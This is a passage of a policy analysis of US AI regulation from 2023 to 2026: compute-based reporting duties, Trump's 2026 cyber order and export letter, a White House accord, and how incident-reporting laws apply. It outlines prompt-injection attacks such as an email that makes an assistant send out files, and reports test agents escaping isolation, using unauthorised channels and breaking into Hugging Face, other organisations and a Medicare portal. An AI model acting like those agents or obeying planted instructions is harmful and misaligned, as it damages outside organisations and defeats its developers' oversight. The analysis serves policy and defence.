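Much of the order did not depend on the size of a training run. Section 4.3 required agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year, including how deploying it might make these systems more vulnerable to failures and attacks. The Department of Homeland Security was to work NIST's voluntary AI framework into guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Officials then had 240 days to start making the guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory, which was the order's clearest route to binding rules for private deployers.

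The order required only a study of open-weight models. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. The study had to cover both the benefits for research and the risk that people would remove a model's safeguards through further training. The section did not stop developers from publishing weights in the meantime.

Section 10 covered the government's own use of AI. It required the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run, to set minimum practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety, including monitoring of deployed systems where appropriate. The office also had to recommend how agencies should test AI, check vendors' claims independently and supervise the systems they bought. The order advised agencies to restrict particular generative AI services after assessing the risks of each, rather than ban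 generative AI outright. The section left out national security systems, which a separate memorandum was to cover.

Section 4.2 also had one provision that applied to hosts. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. These rules relied on a different law, which gives the president economic powers during a national emergency. They might have helped investigators find out who had rented a machine, but they would not have required any host to protect its customers' prompts.

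### What agencies did before the revocation

The order was in force for less than 15 months. Agencies met many of its early deadlines, usually by publishing something.

| Task | Deadline | Position by 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | 90 days | Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and proposed quarterly reporting that September, but had not made the rule final |
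| Advice for banks on AI and cyber security | 150 days | The Treasury published a report in March 2024 |
| Guidelines for critical infrastructure | 180 days | Homeland Security published them in April 2024, and they were still voluntary |
| Study of open weights | 270 days | Commerce's telecommunications agency reported in July 2024, advising the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict publication yet |
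| Rules for federal use | 150 days | The Office of Management and Budget issued them in March 2024 |

Commerce's proposed rule would have made the survey routine by requiring companies to report each quarter any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months. A company would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. A company that fell below the threshold would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the work, which is a light burden for some of the richest companies in the world.

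The Act makes companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government learned anything useful from the January 2024 survey.

Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with 77 other orders and memoranda. He also told two White House councils to review the actions agencies had taken under the revoked documents and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate. The reporting duty was especially easy to end because Commerce had no final regulation to repeal. The federal-use guidance lasted until the Office of Management and Budget replaced it in April 2025. The cloud provisions rested on a 2015 emergency declaration on malicious cyber activity, which also outlasted the order. Trump confirmed that the declaration remained in effect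 in a March 2025 letter to Congress, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

The timing was worst for the infrastructure rules. If Homeland Security finished its guidelines on schedule in late April 2024, the 240-day period for starting to make them mandatory ended in late December, four weeks before Trump took office.

### A product built on a model the size of GPT-4

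A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as

6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each training token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations, just enough to reach the threshold. This estimate doesn't depend on whether the model is later given access to a mailbox, a browser or a password.

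OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. This is a fifth of the threshold:

(2 × 10^25) ÷ 10^26 = 0.2.

Neither training a model of that size nor building a product on it would have triggered the duty. An integrator could have used the model for a chatbot with no tools or for an assistant that reads every mailbox in a firm. Microsoft 365 Copilot ran on GPT-4 when researchers found the EchoLeak flaw. A model five times as large would have reached the threshold, but the reports to Commerce would still not have distinguished the chatbot from the assistant.

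However, a company planning even one training run above the threshold would have had to answer questions about its dual-use foundation models in general. Commerce could therefore have asked OpenAI about a smaller model because a larger one was still in training, provided the smaller one met the order's definition.

In September 2024, Commerce acknowledged in the Federal Register that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use." The threshold was meant for the next generation of models, and Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 3, released a month after the revocation, is well above it. The order also required Commerce to update the threshold regularly. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to thresholds based on computing power in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. A lower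 threshold would have covered more models, but it would not have solved the problem in the Copilot example because it would not have separated safe products from dangerous ones.

### Whether a training trigger misses deployment risk

The argument that such a duty misses deployment-time risk has three premises:

1. A property of training triggers the duty.
2. The risk depends on connections and permissions that someone chooses later.
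3. The developer often cannot see those choices.

The conclusion that the 2023 reporting duty does not detect the risk is largely right, but its premises are weaker than they look.

The first claim is true, since the reporting duty depended on the number of operations used in training. However, a trigger determines only who must report and when, not what they must report. Congress could require every developer above 10^26 operations to report each year on the tools its customers connect to its models. Such a law would use a property of training as its trigger but require reports about deployment. So the argument holds only if the reports required under the order also left out deployment.

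They left out most of it, but the order did ask for red-team results on "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", which seems to cover an agent that sends email. If a developer had reported a high attack success rate from tests like CAISI's, Commerce would have known that any assistant built on the model needed strict limits on its permissions.

But the confidentiality rule would normally have kept Commerce from sharing this information with the integrators who set those permissions. Commerce wanted it mainly to judge which models were fit for the defence industry. A duty to publish the results would probably have helped an ordinary firm choosing an email assistant more.

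A training trigger also has the clear advantage of coming early. A review tied to release comes too late for a model that its developer already uses internally. Under the 2023 duty, Commerce would have learned about a large model up to six months before training began, although the order did not specifically require the developer to report what its internal agents could access.

The evidence for the second premise is strong. A missed link format exposed Copilot's users, a command line exposed Cline's, and an attacker who had taken over a server put Phala's customers at risk. None of these problems existed when the developers trained the models. The malicious Postmark connector would have copied emails no matter which model wrote them.

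But training affects how often an attack gets far enough to use a product's permissions. Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor in Gray Swan's test, and every integrator that switches to it benefits without redesigning its product. A rule that pushed developers to make such improvements could therefore reduce risk in thousands of products, including those whose makers never think about prompt injection. Such a rule would not make broad permissions safe, because attackers can keep trying.

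The third premise is the weakest, because developers often run the finished product themselves. OpenAI operated the Deep Research agent that the ShadowLeak attack targeted, and Anthropic makes Claude for Chrome. In these cases, the developer chooses the tools and can see what they do, so a government that asked would get a useful answer.

A developer that hosts its model can often see part of how another company's product uses it. The company's requests normally include descriptions of the tools the model may call, so the developer could notice that one of them sends email, but it could not tell from the description whether the account behind the tool reaches one mailbox or a thousand. Cline's workflow settings were in a public project, where Anthropic could have read them if it had had a reason to look. When someone else runs an open-weight model, the developer sees nothing of how it is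 used.

Reports from developers could have revealed a model's general weakness and the permissions in products that the developers ran themselves, but not most of the choices that other integrators and deployers made. Even if Commerce had learned about the gap in Copilot's link filter, its power to collect information would not have let it order Microsoft to close the gap.

A duty on developers is the right kind of rule for tampering with training and theft of the weights, because the developer makes the important choices and knows what they are. The order required companies to report their protections against both.

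### The parts of the order about use

"Development-focused" describes the order's reporting duty fairly well, but not the whole order. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. Biden's statement of principles also called for monitoring after deployment.

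The provisions on federal use could have applied directly to the mailbox assistant. If a federal agency had wanted an assistant that could read and send staff email, officials could have required the agency to test the finished system, check the vendor's claims, monitor the assistant in use and remove its permission to send. These requirements would have covered the decisions that the reporting duty missed, regardless of the model's size. A vendor that changed its product to win government business might well have sold the safer version to its other customers too.

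These provisions also had gaps. The minimum practices applied to uses that affect people's rights or safety, so they might not have covered an assistant that summarises office email, even if it could leak a lot of confidential mail. The order listed red-teaming and independent checks on vendors as subjects for recommendations, not as fixed requirements. Its definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies, which the president controls less directly.

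The order would have imposed duties on private deployers only if the infrastructure guidelines became mandatory, which would have required agencies to find suitable powers in existing laws. A power company might eventually have had to limit what its AI systems could do, but a law firm that gave the same systems access to every client's file would probably have had no duty under the order.

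## Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord of 2026

Sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409*, on AI and cyber security, on 2 June 2026. The order grew out of alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but pulled the order at the last minute because technology executives opposed it and the president and his advisers had doubts. The final order gives the government 30 days with a powerful new model before release if the developer agrees, down from 90 days in a leaked draft.

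The reporting duty Biden imposed on developers depended on how much computing power they used in training. The test in Trump's order is how well a model can carry out cyber attacks. This is a more direct measure of danger, but the order imposes no new duty on developers.

### What the order requires, and of whom

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly a list of tasks for federal agencies.

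| Provision | Whom it binds | What it is concerned with |
|---|---|---|
| Binding directives to protect civilian federal systems | Civilian agencies | The government's computers in general, which attackers may use AI to break into |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | The Treasury and other agencies; companies join if they wish | Flaws in any software, which AI now finds quickly |
| Classified benchmark | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | A model's power to attack others |
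| Early government access to models | Agencies, which must design the scheme; developers may stay out | A model's power to attack others |
| No mandatory licensing | Officials carrying out the two provisions above | The limits of the scheme |
| Priority for prosecuting AI-assisted computer crime | The Attorney General; the crimes themselves apply to everyone | People who attack with AI, including some who attack AI systems |

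The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate who scans which software, confirm the flaws found and decide which to fix first. Without something like it, several companies with similar models could send the same volunteer programmer thousands of overlapping reports.

The NSA's director sets the capability threshold for a *covered frontier model* and decides which models meet it. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, who get the model early. The 30 days come before release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

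The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, and gives protecting AI from cyber attacks as an example of security. The order itself does little to provide that protection. Its statement of policy mentions the theft of intellectual property, but none of its provisions directs anyone to guard a model's weights or check whether an agent obeys planted instructions. A presidential memorandum of 5 June does more, directing defence and intelligence officials to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI.

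The EchoLeak attack did not need GPT-4 to have any skill at hacking. A benchmark of hacking skill would therefore rate a weak model as harmless even if an integrator were about to connect it to every mailbox in a firm. Government testers could also use their 30 days to measure resistance to hijacking, which CAISI has already measured. But the order gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role, and it mentions sharing assessments with developers and researchers but not with the integrators who set permissions.

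### What agencies delivered

CISA moved fastest, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June (CISA, 2026). The directive tells civilian agencies how to decide which software flaws to repair first. Its acting director had presented the directive beforehand as a way of carrying out Trump's order, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). Agencies must consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much damage it would do. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports that the time allowed to fix flaws shrank to three days. The directive does not directly bind contractors, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that agencies must review the contracts of those who run their systems.

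The directive applies to software in general. Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules* cites AI as part of the reason for it, because AI may leave defenders less time to respond. The directive would have done little about EchoLeak, which Microsoft repaired on its own servers. It also would not fix an agency's poor choice of permissions, such as letting an assistant send mail from every account, because no software maker will issue a patch for that.

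The access scheme was due on 1 August. On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported an official's statement that the administration had finalised it, but the White House did not publish it. The scheme was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers and whether participating developers may share models with foreign governments.

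Progress on the other two provisions is harder to judge. The clearinghouse was due on 2 July, but a week later the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the Treasury would pay for it, because the department had not specifically asked for money in its 2027 budget. The order gives prosecutors no deadline or target, so it is hard to tell whether they have complied.

### Export controls on a finished model

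Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on sale, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter received on 12 June told the company to block every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

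The government confirmed the main facts. A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes the later letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. Anthropic announced the withdrawal on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the company had restored access worldwide. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them.

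The government's reasons for acting are less certain. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and said that rival models could do the same without a jailbreak. The government published neither its evidence nor its order, so outsiders can't check this account, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small.

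Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets Commerce privately notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such notices about chip sales to China. Export law can also treat giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States as an export, called a *deemed export*, so export rules could apply to a foreign engineer working in California. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

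The Commerce letter was a far stronger tool than Biden's reporting duty because it applied to a finished model, needed no training threshold and took effect the same day, but such letters are also very blunt. Commerce could have used one to cut foreign users off from GPT-4 after EchoLeak, but that would have disabled harmless chatbots along with Copilot and left Microsoft's link filter unchanged. A letter also cannot retrieve weights that a developer has already published.

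The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the June action starkly contradicted the order's promise not to require licences. The legal contradiction is smaller, because the clause says only that nothing in its own section authorises mandatory licensing and does not affect powers under other laws.

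The think tank is more persuasive about the effect on other developers. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wide release. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight. So the voluntary scheme may be close to a licence for the few companies at the frontier, though it would not affect an integrator building on an older model.

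### Hijacked agents, runaway agents and intent

The order's crime provision names three existing laws, on identity fraud, wire fraud and computer access. The computer access law, section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code, is better known as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The order tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break that act, but it doesn't change the act.

The act's broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond one's authorisation, and obtaining information. The word "intentionally" protects people who make mistakes, such as a technician who mistypes an address and ends up in another company's server. The most serious damage offence is sending a program or command and intentionally causing damage. Reckless damage is also a crime, as is damage that nobody foresaw in some cases, but only if the person first got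 in intentionally and without authorisation.

The Supreme Court read part of the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, which his department forbade. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter.

**A person hijacks someone else's agent.** Suppose an outsider emails hidden instructions to a firm, and the firm's assistant obeys them and sends out private files. The outsider's intent is fairly easy to prove, because the instructions are in the email. Unauthorised access is harder to prove, because the outsider never logged in and the assistant was allowed to read everything it took. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that the firm's own software gave the files away. A prosecutor would reply that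 the outsider used the assistant to enter a mailbox they had no right to enter, and that *Van Buren* concerned a man with a valid login. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument, since otherwise a thief could escape the law by tricking a program into stealing for them. If the email made the assistant delete files, the offence of sending a damaging command would also fit well.

The Cline attack would be easier to prosecute because it involved a stolen token, but prosecutors would first have to find the culprit. Prosecution also would not change the permissions that let another attacker try.

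In 2026, AI companies' own agents entered systems nobody had told them to enter. A court can convict a person or a company, but not a program, and a company's intent must come from the people who act for it. If nobody at the company wanted the agent to enter the other system, nobody accessed it intentionally, even if someone was careless in setting up a test. For the same reason, the lesser damage offences do not apply, however much harm the agent did.

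The answer changes if an engineer tells an agent to get a rival's files by any means that works. The engineer wanted the break-in, even if the agent chose the method. The case is harder if a company knows from earlier runs that its agent tends to break into outside systems, and runs it again behind the same weak barriers. Most people would call that reckless, but under section 1030 recklessness is enough only for the damage, not for the access. A prosecutor would probably have to show that staff knew a break-in was practically certain, and that argument is largely untested for AI agents. Victims with large enough losses can sue under the act, but they face the same problem because they must also prove a violation.

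### The accord of 29 September

The accord that Trump signed with six companies addresses the runaway agent more directly. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) quotes the companies' promise that their tools will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Showing that a company broke this promise would not require proof of intent, but the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not a law that courts can enforce.

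Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers in the one-page text:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes them if they don't.
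3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from both and oversees the whole arrangement.

This structure is sensible, and banks and listed companies use similar ones. It also covers training, so it could catch a dangerous agent that a developer uses only internally. But much of its effectiveness depends on the auditor, and 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026), a Hungarian news report, points out that the companies in effect choose their own.

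Hindustan Times reports that auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. An assistant with access to every mailbox could pass that test, since its integrator may have wanted it to have that access. To catch the risk, an auditor would have to assess whether the design itself was safe.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the accord. It seems to cover their own agents, such as Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Deep Research. Microsoft did not sign, so the accord would not have applied to Copilot. Cline and the inference providers that leaked prompts did not sign either. The text refers to companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them, but Crowell & Moring doubts whether deployers in general will adopt it.

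The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law "over time". In October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles.

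On the day of the accord, Trump also signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in statutes and older documents. The order changes no security duties. Officials had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of the new term. If Congress adopted a definition, it could change which systems existing AI laws cover. Anyone searching for federal AI policy already needs to use both terms.

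### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the *Super Intelligence Force*, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They all answer to Trump and his chief of staff.

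The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027, so its conclusions were not yet due in December 2026. The leaders agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security and infrastructure, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on "model control and accountability". They also planned a system for companies to report incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

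That fits the charter's aim of dealing with threats while preventing overregulation, and it fits Clayton's view. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he rejects a pause in development and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, predicts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that Clayton will encourage the six companies to form a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body that sets rules for its own industry. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton oversaw one such body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Nguyen supports the idea, but he notes that the financial body has public-interest directors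 and thousands of members, and he doubts that anyone would trust six AI companies to define safety for themselves. He would admit hospitals, banks and other deployers as members, which would bring in people who know what these systems can reach.

### The dispute over voluntary measures

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to its speed. CISA issued its directive eight days after the order, and six rival companies signed the accord while Congress was still debating a bill. Voluntary standards are also easier to change than laws when a new kind of attack appears.

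They also argue that the companies have the expertise. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee frontier models alone (*Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*). This is a good reason for officials to work with developers, but a weaker reason to make cooperation optional. Gupta himself suggests a joint body with regulatory authority, funded by the AI companies.

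On competition with China, Clayton argues that it would be a mistake for the United States to hold back while other countries develop the technology, and that the risk of not being first is high. This argument has force against a rule that could delay a new model for months, but much less against rules about deployment. Requiring an email assistant to ask before it sends a message doesn't slow any training run and gives a foreign competitor very little advantage.

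Some critics think the measures are too weak. CSIS doubts that the order will change much in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. It also questions why the Treasury leads the clearinghouse when most of the government's technical expertise is elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service says there would be a gap if a major developer declined to take part, or if 30 days were too short to find a problem.

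Others worry that officials have too much discretion. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warns that the government could use the choice of trusted partners against companies it dislikes. His worry is plausible because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over it when Commerce sent its letter. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that no published rule constrained it. The center wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. In June, Anthropic similarly accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set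 out in law.

Both groups of critics may be right, because they are looking at different companies. The government can withdraw the products of a few frontier developers without publishing a reason, but the order and the accord place no new duties on anyone who connects those models to email accounts and command lines.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that research centres that already do classified government work check the NSA's assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The checks would take extra time, but these centres already have the secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts keep them from depending on AI companies for money.

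Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that voluntary programmes can work only when they create real accountability. She gave the example of reporting software flaws privately to the software's maker, a practice that matured once companies had a place to receive reports, timetables for acting on them and legal protection for the people who sent them.

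## The 2026 break-ins by AI companies' own agents and the duty to report them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Each company largely decided for itself whom to tell and when. The affected organisations heard about the break-ins between one day and about a month after the company found out.

| Incident | Break-in | Company found it | Company told the organisation | Company's role became public |
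|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic agents at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but one could not be reached | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August, by the 12th | 10 September | 24 September |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular site for sharing AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into part of the site's working systems, looking for material that would help them pass. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. Three days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging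 Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

The one day between discovery and notice was short, but OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the first came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down and told the maker of its software about the flaw on 6 July. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

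Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell outside that period, so the public account of how staff handled them comes mainly from OpenAI.

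### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by the next day. The agents were taking tests built by Irregular, Anthropic's outside partner. Both companies believed the test environment had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding, it did. The agents mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

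In the most serious case, an agent reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, an agent published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, after a weekend. When it published its account on 30 July, it had made contact with only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

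The earliest break-ins were in April, so at least one went undetected for 85 days or more. Once Anthropic looked, it found the problem in a day. One company's disclosure led a competitor to find break-ins that nobody else had reported, which is the best evidence from this affair for making incidents public. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review after the Hugging Face incident.

### The Medicare timeline

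An OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a website that the agency Services Australia ran. Researchers could use the site to look up statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the information consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

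Most reporting deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI has said only that it learned of this one in August. Documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company may have known slightly earlier, since HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying Guardian Australia, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September, almost a month after the company first knew. OpenAI has faced criticism for not reporting the breach at that meeting.

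Taking 12 August as the latest possible date of discovery, the delay divides into two parts:

- 18 June to 12 August: 55 days before discovery
- 12 August to 10 September: 29 days between discovery and notice
- 55 + 29 = 84 days in all.

The total mixes two time zones. The access happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Sydney. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in Sydney, when it was still 9 September in California. The gap is 83 days if both dates are taken from the same time zone. A one-day difference hardly matters here, but a law with a 24-hour deadline needs to specify when the 24 hours begin.

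The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public five days later and complained about the wait. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the Australian government accounted for nine more days.

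At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Why a duty that starts at release comes too late

All of these break-ins happened during a company's own testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the agent in the Medicare case ran on an unreleased model under evaluation. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A reporting duty that began at public release would have come too late for the Medicare case and might never have applied to the prototype.

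Release dates are less decisive for the other models. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face attack, and selected partners already had GPT-5.6 by then. Two of Anthropic's three incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Both models are now public, but Anthropic did not say whether they were on sale at the time of the tests. In any case, the companies ran these tests without the safeguards they put around public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its agents did. If so, even a careful review of the public version would have missed the danger.

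### Applying five reporting laws to the Medicare breach

The most relevant law is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models, released or not, with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California had authority over the company even though the victim was in Australia. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train the model in the Medicare case, but a leading model of 2026 would probably exceed the threshold.

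SB 53 requires a developer to report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
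2. a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means that one event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

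The Medicare breach injured nobody and exposed little of value, which rules out the first three. The agent got past the portal's restrictions, but no published account describes it deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the breach in California, even though the law was in force and covered the company.

The Hugging Face attack comes closer to the fourth definition. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's agents communicated through unauthorised channels and got around controls meant to isolate them. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke deception. Lawyers could still dispute whether using an unauthorised channel amounts to deceiving the developer. OpenAI announced the attack in a blog post two days after detecting it, but that does not replace a report to the state. Reports under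 SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company filed one.

The other four laws did not apply to OpenAI in the Medicare case, for different reasons. The dates below assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline, and the date it would have given | Why it did or did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
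| California's SB 53 | Developer, to the state's emergency office | 15 days: 27 August | In force and covered OpenAI, but the harm was probably too small |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer, to the state | 72 hours: 15 August | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developer of a very capable general-purpose model, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 5 days for a serious cyber security breach: 17 August | In force, but excludes testing before a model reaches the market |
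| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of a digital product, to national and EU cyber security bodies | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details: 13 and 15 August | Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the portal was not OpenAI's product |
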